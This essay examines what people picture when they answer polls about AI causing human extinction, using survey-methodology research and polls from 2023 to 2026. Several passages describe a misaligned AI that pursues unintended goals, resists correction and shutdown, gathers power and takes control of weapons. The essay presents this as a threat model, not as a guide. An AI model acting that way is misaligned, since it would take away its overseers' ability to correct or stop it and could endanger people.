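# What people picture when they answer survey questions about AI catastrophe

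## How people turn a survey question into something they can answer

Since 2023, polling companies have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Reports of such polls usually add these two groups into one headline number, in this case 46%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a headline number of 27%, the share of 3,008 registered voters in the United States who thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. An extinction question here means any survey question about AI ending or wiping out humanity, including both of these.

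Readers can't learn from either number what the respondents were thinking about. The intended reading of an extinction question is the danger that the people who write it or quote its results have in mind. Often this is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists their attempts to correct it. A respondent may instead think of a film, of her sister losing a call centre job, or of nothing in particular. The respondent's picture is the scenario she has in mind, if any, and it can differ from the intended reading without anyone noticing.

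### From question to ticked box

Survey researchers mostly describe how people answer questions using a model that came out of cognitive psychology in the 1980s. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) described answering an attitude question as four processes: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, combining them into a judgement, and choosing a response. In *Respondents' Understanding of Survey Questions*, a chapter of their book on the model, Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) warned that people can misread even a well-formulated question, and so answer one the researcher never meant to ask.

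Comprehension includes linking each key term to a concept, a sub-step listed in Effortmark's *Book review* of the 2000 volume. In YouGov's sentence, "AI" could mean a chatbot, software that screens job applications, or an armed walking robot. "Cause" could mean that AI does the killing, or that it sets off something else that does, such as a nuclear war. "The end of the human race" means literal extinction to some readers, while others may take it as the end of human life as they know it. The sentence also gives no date, so one person may be thinking of the next ten years and another of the next thousand.

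Then the respondent searches memory. Tourangeau and Rasinski compared this search to drawing a sample that includes too many of the beliefs that come to mind most easily. Recent or frequent use makes a belief easier to recall, but neither has much to do with how strongly the person holds it. Job loss should come to mind easily for many Americans, since 64% of the 1,099 adults YouGov (2026) surveyed expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. All this happens in seconds, while the respondent probably wants to finish the questionnaire.

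Sometimes people search their memory and find nothing relevant to the question. Tourangeau and Rasinski studied this by asking about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. When the question came straight after a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill and 55% didn't know. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured it and 62.5% didn't know. Support did not rise when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire (8.8%). Apparently some people took the bill for an anti-inflation measure because they had just been reading about inflation. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was. Someone who has no idea how software could kill everyone may similarly use the neighbouring questions to guess what a question about AI catastrophe means.

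At the judgement step, people can correctly use "concerned" to reflect either how likely an event is or how bad it would be. Two people might agree that the chance of AI ending humanity is one in a hundred, but one is not very concerned because the chance is low, while the other is very concerned because of what the event would mean for everyone, including children. This is one reason to expect different numbers from YouGov's wording and from a question about likelihood, such as the one behind Jain's 27%, although the two polls also differ in date and sample.

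The respondent still has to fit the judgement to the options. When YouGov later asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 14% were very concerned, 26% somewhat, 26% not very and 19% not at all. People who feel faint unease and people whose dread falls just short of "very" both choose "somewhat concerned", and both count in full towards the headline number. Respondents also edit their answers at this point, and Tourangeau and Rasinski describe them checking an answer against what they said earlier or what seems socially acceptable.

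Some answers depend more on the form of the question than on anything the respondent recalled. Acquiescence, in the narrow sense, is the tendency to pick the positive option whatever the question is about. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives two main explanations for it: agreeing feels polite, and it saves the effort of thinking. Researchers see it mostly with agree–disagree scales and live interviewers, whereas YouGov's panel members answer online and rate their concern. Acquiescence in a broader sense is still possible, because a question about the possibility that AI will end the human race suggests that there is something to be concerned about. A person without a view can go along with that suggestion by ticking "somewhat concerned". The phrase "if at all" weakens the suggestion but doesn't remove it.

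Respondents don't necessarily go through the steps in order. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model was still producing useful research after thirty years, but that it neglects how hard people try and how much they treat a survey as a conversation.

### A hundred cigarettes

People often misread survey questions even when the subject is familiar. Conrad and Schober (2005), in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, describe a study they ran with Suessbrick. In it, 125 New Yorkers in a laboratory used a telephone to answer the tobacco questions from the US Current Population Survey, a large government survey. They then filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the words to mean, and answered the original questions again with standard definitions alongside. Over 59%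 of the time, a respondent's understanding differed from the designers' on at least one point. In 45% of those cases the answer proved unreliable.

In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, Schober and colleagues (2018) examined 131 interviews about tobacco. The opening question was whether the person had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their entire life, and 12% changed their answer once they had a standard definition. Some people had counted marijuana, pipes or cigars. Others had left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or hadn't bought themselves. These differences in interpretation sent 10% of respondents down the wrong branch of the survey, as smokers or non-smokers.

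More than half of the mismatches in the earlier study did not change the answer, and the same may hold for AI. Someone who pictures film robots might be just as concerned about the danger that the question's author had in mind. But cigarettes are easy to define, and Conrad and Schober's evidence suggests that people's interpretations vary at least as much for the words in attitude questions, so part of what a survey measures may be how people interpret its wording. Respondents also seldom notice that they may have misread a term. In one of Conrad and Schober's web experiments, people who knew they could click for a definition did so in only 23% of the cases that were hard to classify without one.

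Giving everyone a definition works well for a question about cigarettes. But for a question about extinction, the definition would in effect describe how AI might kill everyone, which could easily change the attitude being measured. Conrad and Schober were unsure whether anyone could clarify attitude questions without biasing the answers.

### Five pictures

The pictures worth telling apart are these, each with an invented answer to show the type.

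| Picture | What the respondent has in mind | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film robots | Hostile machines of the kind seen in *The Terminator* | "They'll hunt us down like in the movie." |
| Job loss or social decline | AI takes people's work, skills or human contact; people survive, but live worse | "Nobody will have a job and kids won't know how to think." |
| Misuse | People do harm with AI as their tool | "Some terrorist will get it to design a virus." |
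| Misaligned agent | An AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction | "It'll be chasing some target, we'll be in the way, and it won't let us switch it off." |
| No picture | Concern without a scenario | "I don't know, it just scares me." |

The scenarios people picture differ in how far they stray from the question's wording. Mass unemployment is not literally extinction. A terrorist's virus that killed everyone would be, and a person who pictured it has understood YouGov's sentence correctly, even if whoever cites the result meant misaligned agents. Film robots are harder to classify because many of them are misaligned agents. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, for example, turns on humanity when its operators try to shut it down.

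Real answers mix these categories. In another invented reply, a respondent says, "The army will put AI in charge of the missiles and one day it'll decide we're the enemy." The missiles and the machine that turns on its makers could come from a film. Putting AI in charge of the missiles is reckless, which points to misuse, but the AI also decides for itself to act against its makers' wishes, as a misaligned system would. The respondent probably never chose between these interpretations. "We'll lose control of it" is just as hard to classify. Experts use "loss of control" for a situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems, but a respondent may mean that companies are moving too fast, or that she can't avoid AI at work any more.

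### Asking people what they meant

An open-ended follow-up is the cheapest way to find out what people picture. After respondents tick a box, they explain their answer in their own words in a text field. Researchers can put this question to the whole sample and so count how often each picture comes up among thousands of people. But people type very little ("scary", "seen the films"), and nobody can ask them which films they mean. They also tend to give reasons instead of describing what they picture, and a reason like "companies only care about profit" would fit job loss, misuse and a misaligned agent alike. Someone who writes about jobs may also have thought of something worse.

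A web probe is also a typed question, but it is about how people understood the survey question rather than their opinion, so it gets closer to what they pictured. Examples are "What kind of AI did you have in mind?" and "What did you take 'the end of the human race' to mean?" As with the follow-up, nobody can ask people to clarify a vague reply, and unwilling people leave the box blank. Each probe also covers only a phrase the researcher already suspected was a problem, so a probe about "AI" won't reveal trouble with "concerned".

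In a cognitive interview, a researcher talks a survey question through with one person at a time. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong's guidelines on the method describe interviewing a small, deliberately chosen group. Participants answer the question, then explain how and why they answered as they did while the interviewer probes further; some think aloud as they go. General guidance is 5 to 15 interviews a round, which is enough to discover an interpretation nobody had thought of but far too few to estimate how much of the public shares it. Participants are also likely to think harder than ordinary respondents. Someone who would have ticked "somewhat concerned" with nothing in mind may build a scenario because the interviewer is waiting for one. Survey researchers seldom conduct these interviews, especially for new online surveys, as Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) complain in *Where's the Evidence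 that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*

An interviewer's question can also suggest a picture the respondent did not have. Conrad and colleagues analysed 67 cognitive interviews about a draft questionnaire on Latino health. In 41 of them, the interviewer asked whether the respondent had read a question in one particular, unlikely way. For instance, after a question about judging people by their own actions, the interviewer asked whether they had thought mainly of judgements by strangers. In the other 26, the interviewer asked openly whom they had pictured doing the judging. People who heard the unlikely reading affirmed it over five times as often as people in the open group volunteered it. Some of the gap arises because recognising an idea is easier than producing one, but the researchers had chosen these readings because few people were likely to have had them in mind. Similarly,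 asking "Were you thinking of robots taking over?" would probably lead many people to say yes, including some who had not pictured it.

### Sorting the answers

Researchers code typed answers by sorting them into categories, then count the answers in each category to get percentages. They define each category, and coders (or, increasingly, software) assign every answer to one or more categories.

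The number of people counted under a topic depends on how the topic is defined. When YouGov interviewed UK residents about AI, its write-up included the topic "AI misuse and online harms", which an AI-generated description defined as covering fraud, scams, crime, deepfakes and abusive content. A man who talked about the manipulation of news and social media, and expected it to "all end in chaos", appears under a different topic. A broader definition of misuse would have included him and raised the total. None of the harms YouGov listed comes close to killing everyone, so the number of people worried about misuse in this sense can't be used as the number who picture misuse leading to extinction. Results also depend on whether researchers count mentions or people. Ethics, fairness and social impact received more mentions than misuse, but more people raised misuse (32% against 26%).

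To check that the categories don't depend on one person's taste, two coders can sort the same answers independently. Raw agreement flatters them when a category is rare. Suppose that, out of 200 answers, each coder marks 20 as describing a misaligned agent, but they overlap on only 8. They then disagree on 24 answers and agree on 176, or 88%. Two people who each marked a tenth of the answers at random would already agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

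$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the 88% agreement that looked excellent is poor on this scale. Even a good kappa would not show that the coding is correct, because two coders who learned the same rulebook can make the same mistake.

Even coders who make no mistakes can sort only what people wrote, and people write their explanations after they have ticked the box. If Tourangeau and Rasinski are right that respondents often put together an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, then asking for reasons makes them search their memory again, and they may recall different things. For example, a woman who ticked "very concerned" out of general gloom might, when asked why, remember an article about armed drones and write about that. The coder would then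 file her answer under misuse. Researchers could ask the open question first, so that she has no earlier answer to justify, but she would then answer the extinction question with drones already on her mind.

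## YouGov's question on whether AI will end the human race

The extinction question that gave YouGov (2023) its headline figure of 46% was the last of three asked on 3 April 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some large AI systems. YouGov first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether people supported the pause, quoting the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". All 20,810 respondents had therefore read about AI overtaking human intelligence and the leaders' fears for humanity before they said how concerned they were that AI would end the human race.

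YouGov took up some of the criticism it received from journalists and on social media, and ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It made these changes:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and moved the pause question to after the extinction question.
- It opened by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
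- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before it asked about concern, and skipped the concern question for anyone who answered "impossible".
- It asked about eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI.
- It interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults, which makes little difference.

This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. One in ten thought it impossible for AI to end humanity. Another company, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results.

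So the warning in the pause question can't account for much of the 46%, at least not in any simple way. But YouGov made all the changes at once and did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions, so nobody can tell what each change did. Dropping the warning probably lowered concern, while opening with questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. YouGov did randomise the wording of the pause question. Support was 57% when the question left out the letter, 61% with the original wording and 60% when YouGov added the critics' arguments. But support with the original wording had been 69% on 3 April. An eight-point fall within days, with the wording unchanged, suggests that the exact match on extinction was partly luck.

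Both versions kept "AI", "cause" and "the end of the human race", which people can read differently, so someone who pictured film robots on 3 April would presumably have pictured them a week later too. The second poll is good evidence that the 46% result is repeatable, but it doesn't show what those respondents had in mind.

### Eight other ways to end humanity

The other causes are the most useful part of the redesign because they show how people answer the same question when it isn't about AI. YouGov's write-up reports how concerned respondents were about all nine causes and how likely they thought six of them were.

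| Cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | – |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending the human race. The figure for AI was 46%, which is 21 points above an alien invasion and 20 below nuclear war. The alien figure is a good reason not to read too much into the 46% on its own. The question may produce some concern even when there is next to nothing to be concerned about, but subtracting the alien figure from the AI figure wouldn't correct for this, because some people do believe in hostile aliens, and nobody knows how much they overlap with the people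 concerned about AI.

Most respondents were concerned about some causes but not others, with only 10% concerned about all nine and 17% about none. People who often used AI tools were much more concerned about AI than people who never did (63% against 37%), yet the two groups hardly differed on nuclear weapons (70% against 69%). This might mean that users know more about what AI can do, although age could also explain some of it. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of people aged 65 and over. Young people were also about twice as likely to be concerned about extinction in general, before YouGov had named any cause (62% against 29%). So part of what looks like concern about AI among the young is a gloomier view of humanity's prospects. YouGov's panel members sign up themselves and answer online. If the panel has too few people who rarely go online,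 and those people also rarely use AI, the headline number would be slightly too high.

### The conjunction fallacy

Early in the second poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race. Only 43% said they were concerned, fewer than said the same about AI causing it. YouGov concluded that naming a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy.

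The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose someone says there is a 10% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 20% chance that it will rain and the match will be cancelled. She has made a mistake, because every day on which both happen is a day on which it rains. Extinction works the same way. Every future in which AI ends humanity is one in which humanity ends, so over any given period

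$$P(\text{extinction caused by AI}) \le P(\text{extinction from any cause}).$$

The gap is only three points for AI, about the poll's margin of error, but it's 23 points for nuclear weapons. Since 17% were concerned about none of the nine causes, 83% were concerned about at least one, compared with 43% who were concerned about extinction in general. At least 40% of the sample, far too many to attribute to noise, must therefore have been concerned about a particular way for humanity to end without having said, earlier in the same questionnaire, that they were concerned about it ending at all.

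I don't think "fallacy" is the right word for it, though the report's only evidence is YouGov's own totals.

The inequality is about probabilities, but YouGov had asked about concern. A mother can be more concerned about her son's motorcycle than about the fact that he'll die one day, without making a logical mistake. People tend to be concerned about things they can picture, prevent or blame someone for. The likelihood answers would make a fairer test, but they don't clearly show the fallacy either. Although 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 51% thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. People could consistently give both answers if they took the question about nuclear weapons to have no deadline.

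A simpler explanation is that, on Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, people answer from whatever comes to mind. "The end of the human race" may bring up very little, whereas "nuclear weapons" brings up Hiroshima, Russia and many films. Something similar seems to have happened in early 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about "a technology" ending the human race and 41% were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and 66% had been concerned about them in 2023. Unless that fear had fallen sharply, many people didn't think of nuclear weapons when they answered. They may well have been thinking of computers, smartphones, television and social media, which the same survey asked about.

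YouGov's more modest claim, that naming a cause raises concern, still holds without the fallacy. It also means that some of the 46% were concerned about AI only after being asked about it. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes from a list, only 9–16% in each country included robots or AI.

### What "concerned about the possibility" measures

Far more people thought an act of God likely to end humanity (62%) than were concerned about it (42%), so at least a fifth of the sample considered it likely and were not concerned. Many of them were probably religious people who expect the world to end as God intends and don't dread it. For AI the two figures were almost the same, 44% and 46%, but the people who were concerned were not necessarily the people who thought it likely. The similar totals make it easy to mistake the headline figure for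 the share of people who think AI will probably kill everyone. AI also ranked seventh of the nine causes by likelihood and fifth by concern, so people seem to find it more worrying than its likelihood alone would explain.

One objection to YouGov's wording is that some people will use "concerned" to say how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. Saying you are "not at all concerned" about the end of the human race sounds callous, even if you are sure it won't happen. Respondents also guess why a pollster is asking, so someone who wants companies to be more careful with AI might tick "somewhat concerned" to get that across. Both habits would push the headline number up.

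The 2023 figures show that respondents' concern reflected a mixture of how bad they thought extinction would be and how likely they thought it was. About 90% answered the concern question, and the other 10% thought it impossible for AI to end humanity and skipped it. If those who answered had all been judging only how bad extinction would be, nearly all of them should have been concerned, but only about half were. If they had all been judging only how likely it was, an act of God would have come close to nuclear weapons instead of landing below AI. The proportions can't be worked out from the totals. The mixture also affects how to read trends, because people who are judging how bad extinction would be have no reason to change their answer when AI comes to seem more or less dangerous.

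### From 2023 to 2026

YouGov has kept asking the question, mostly in samples of about 1,100 adult citizens with a margin of error of around four points.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 45% |

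The November 2023 figure comes from a single question that YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji), a summary of YouGov's results, reports the low point at the end of 2024 and a figure of 49% among people who say they know a great deal about AI. The ten-point fall and nine-point recovery are both too large to be sampling error.

Concern about extinction recovered as people became more negative about AI in general. Between March and June 2025, the share concerned about extinction rose from 37% to 43%, and YouGov (2025) also found that the shares very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity rose by about five points. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% to 47%. This looks more like growing unease about AI in general than a change in people's views on extinction. Fear for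 their own jobs doesn't seem to have caused it, since 35% of workers were concerned about losing work to AI in June 2025, the same share as in March 2024.

In the spring 2026 poll, YouGov put the extinction question last of the 30 it published. By then respondents had been asked about many possible harms, including deepfakes, surveillance and the creation of harmful weapons, and had just said whether they would trust military leaders or AI systems more with decisions about deadly force. These questions could have given them ideas about how AI might end humanity. Still, respondents did not give the same answer for every harm. Between 37% and 63% were very concerned about each of the other harms, but only 18% were very concerned about extinction, and another 18% weren't sure.

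The overall figure doesn't show the growing gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By mid-September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a very similar rise on a much vaguer question, with the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life growing from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. Liberals who have come to dislike AI for any reason may simply be more willing to say they are concerned about it ending the human race. But Pew's figure for conservative Republicans fell by 14 points while YouGov's figure for conservatives hardly moved, so the extinction answers can't only reflect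 general attitudes to AI.

Other pollsters, using different wording, got higher numbers in September 2026, after warnings from AI companies' own leaders. Politico asked 2,064 Americans on 13–15 September how great a risk there was of AI destroying humanity. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% a moderate one. Counting "moderate" as worry brings the total to 63%, but a person can call a risk moderate and still expect nothing to happen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It's much easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end of the human race".

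Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, and 52% chose the first and 33% the second. This question gets closer to what people picture than any version of YouGov's. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worried about people using them to harm others. Misuse worries more people, but many worry about both. Since both polls asked about harm, which includes scams and deepfakes as well as mass death, neither shows which danger people picture when asked about extinction.

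Some people may expect AI to destroy humanity without expecting it to become more intelligent than humans. Android Central (2025) said in a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, citing a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. In the same poll, 61% called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, some respondents must have held both views. They may have pictured a person misusing AI or an unintelligent machine controlling missiles, or they may have called most statements about AI "likely" without comparing them.

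### Likely, but not a priority

Jain's main figure, that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, comes from a poll by The Argument, an online magazine, from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Only 6% of the same voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both, and even they may have chosen AI because of jobs.

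The title of Jain's piece describes the 25% as people who don't care, which the poll results don't establish. Voters could choose only two issues, and most people choose things a government might deal with soon, such as prices or health care. Someone can think extinction is likely in five hundred years, or think it likely but see nothing politicians could do about it. People also use "likely" loosely about the end of the world. In the April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans, including 30% of adults under 30, told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next ten years, though presumably few of them were planning their lives around it.

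The gap suggests that for most of the 27%, the answer isn't connected to much else they think or want. A voter who clearly pictured AI killing her family within her lifetime would probably put it in her top two, so most of these people probably picture something distant or vague, or nothing at all. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest, and that polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. On that view, the 27% have a real belief that hasn't yet affected their politics. But many may have had no belief until the pollster asked, like the people who gave opinions on the Monetary Control Bill. A serious AI disaster would probably alarm people in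 either case, so it wouldn't show which explanation was right. A better test would be to ask people what they had pictured as soon as they answered "likely".

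## Why people reject the statement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and then asked them to explain their answers in their own words. It asked for their reasons, not what they had pictured, and analysed only the explanations of people who disagreed.

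The question was whether people agreed with a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble was more than twice as long and presented it as a way to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about AI's most severe risks.

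The statement doesn't give a date or describe the AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* is clearer, listing malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks and attributing the threat to human existence to "future AIs". People may also reject the statement because they think that AI won't cause extinction, that nobody needs to deal with the risk now, or that it shouldn't be listed alongside nuclear war.

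### The statement in opinion polls

On 2–3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. After adjusting the results to match the population on age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, the researchers estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. They also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed it, and estimated that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. The four-point gap between disagreement and opposition may mean that a few people thought the statement exaggerated without opposing its aim, but it could also come from the different answer scales.

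Other pollsters got different figures. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI* reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023. That October, the polling company Deltapoll put the statement to about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for the British government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, including the United States, where Rethink Priorities had found twice that share. In a separate British poll, Dupont (2023), writing for the consultancy Public First, found that 48% agreed, 12% disagreed and 40% took neither side.

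Because so many people take neither side, the share who disagree probably depends a good deal on the answer options and who is surveyed. The British government's summary also quotes the statement without the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, some may have been agreeing that extinction in general is worth preventing.

### 342 explanations

Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, surveyed 1,101 people, again American adults on Prolific, none of whom had taken part in the organisation's earlier AI surveys. After answering, they had to "briefly describe" why they agreed, disagreed or did neither. The researchers coded the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, which they report as 31.2% of the sample. This group was young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight the results to match the population.

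Lance Bush coded the answers, then David Moss reviewed his codes and coded the answers again. Because Moss could see Bush's codes, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working separately. An answer could count under several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | People | What they objected |
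|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | Other dangers matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | AI won't wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | AI isn't a threat at the moment |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | People program AI, or will regulate it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | AI will do good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | 17 | AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | The fear comes from films and fiction |
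| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | AI has no body |

Each percentage is the share of people who wrote down a particular reason, and more may have held it. Bush and Moss coded only what people explicitly wrote, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying extinction. People outside the 23.4% did not necessarily think AI could wipe out humanity.

Rethink Priorities' press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), misreports one of these figures. It gives the share who thought AI was not yet a threat as 7.9%, but that counts only the people who also mentioned other priorities. The full share was 21.6%.

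We can learn very little from some explanations about why the person disagreed. Someone who expects AI to bring benefits hasn't said whether it could also end humanity, and a few people who mentioned benefits wanted controls on AI. One quoted answer under this theme lists better decision-making, healthcare advances, innovation and economic growth in such smooth, general terms that a chatbot may well have written it.

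### Objecting to the comparison

The largest group, about 123 people, thought other things mattered more. Many took the statement to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Another was no fan of AI but didn't think it was that serious, and a third thought AI risks deserved some consideration but found the comparison extreme. These people could agree with most of what the signatories believe and still tick "disagree".

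People's answers depend heavily on how they read the word "alongside". The researchers point out that it could mean that AI matters as much as the other risks, that it is roughly in the same class, or only that it should be one of the many risks governments work on. Someone who considers AI a real but smaller danger than nuclear war would reject the statement on the strictest reading and accept it on the loosest. Many people probably hold this view, since far more of YouGov's respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons than about AI. Rethink Priorities also found that people in Britain were much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

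People had reasons besides the comparison for ranking AI lower. Many brought up climate change, which the signatories hadn't mentioned, and about 27 of the 123 also said AI was not a threat yet. We can't tell from a ranking what a person had in mind. Someone who says war is worse than AI may be comparing war with human extinction or with job losses.

These answers help explain an apparent conflict in the results on age. In YouGov's poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Yet in the June survey, people aged 18–24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although most of them still agreed. Among the 342, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, against 27.8% of the older half. YouGov would record a young person who worries about AI but worries more about the climate as concerned, while Rethink Priorities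 would record her as disagreeing. The researchers warn that they looked for age differences after collecting the data, so a larger study should check this difference.

If the same proportion applied to the June survey, where 26% disagreed, about 9% of all respondents would have disagreed and mentioned other priorities. This is a rough calculation from an unrepresentative sample, but it suggests that quite a few of those who disagreed don't dismiss the risk.

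### Rejecting some other danger

Many of the 74 people who said "not yet" seem to have been thinking about the AI they already knew. One described current systems as "just taking information and rewriting it". Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably, and concluded that "we're not close to this". The Center for AI Safety was worried about future systems, so these people were rejecting a claim the signatories hadn't made. They hadn't misread the statement, though, because it mentions only "AI", which to most people in 2023 meant chatbots and voice assistants.

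The researchers were struck by how many respondents thought it was enough to say that AI couldn't cause extinction today. Perhaps they also assumed that it wouldn't become dangerous soon, or that there would be time to react if it did. The word "priority" may also have contributed. In everyday speech it often means the thing to deal with first, and it makes sense to deal with a war that is already happening before a danger that may come in twenty years. Dupont argues for starting early because comparable technical problems have often taken decades to solve, while many estimates in 2023 put human-level AI only one or two decades away.

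Other people thought that a dangerous AI would have to be like a person. About 17 answered that AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do harm. One argued that AI is unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotions. These respondents apparently pictured a machine that turns on people out of anger, hatred or ambition, and they were right that no such machine existed. But the usual argument that a misaligned agent could be dangerous doesn't assume it has feelings. Dupont argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so a system could come into conflict with people while pursuing an ordinary task.

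Most people don't seem to think a machine needs feelings to be dangerous. In Dupont's polling, 65% of the British public thought an AI much more intelligent than humans was possible, but only 29% thought a program that feels emotions was. In a separate poll, 70% said AI at least as intelligent as a human would be dangerous.

Only two people mentioned AI's lack of a body. One thought AI could take over the world only if someone gave it "a physical presence", and the other asked how it could kill everyone without a body. Both seem to have pictured a robot, or at least something that has to do its own killing. In Dupont's illustration of how an AI system might attack people, the system develops new conventional, biological and nuclear weapons and takes control of them, so the weapons would do the killing.

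About ten people dismissed the danger as science fiction. Some were guessing at what other people pictured, like the one who thought that those worried about AI "watch a little too many sci fi movies". We can't tell from this how many of the 342 had a film in mind themselves, since people can picture a scene from a film without mentioning it.

### Rejecting the danger the signatories meant

The people who said that AI would always be under human control come closest to answering the signatories. Several of them had evidently considered whether AI could take over and decided that it couldn't, because people write the programs. One wrote that AI will "only do as programed". Another pointed out that companies had stopped their systems from producing illegal or sexual content, and took this as proof that companies could control exactly what AI does.

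This is a reasonable description of ordinary software, such as a payroll program, where a programmer has written out each step. Developers instead train modern AI systems by trial and error. Dupont explains that they reward a system when its behaviour looks right, without knowing what it is trying to do internally. A content filter shows that companies can influence what their systems do, but that is far from exact control. So these respondents disagree with the signatories about how AI works, and an explanation could in principle change their minds. However, the researchers suggest that such views might be more deep-seated than a simple misunderstanding.

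One respondent asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, and admitted they didn't fully understand the subject. Dupont accepted in 2023 that switching off any one AI system would be relatively easy, but expected it to become harder as the economy came to depend on such systems, just as nobody could now switch off electricity. A system pursuing a goal would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal afterwards. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would notice the problem while they could still turn the system off without much disruption.

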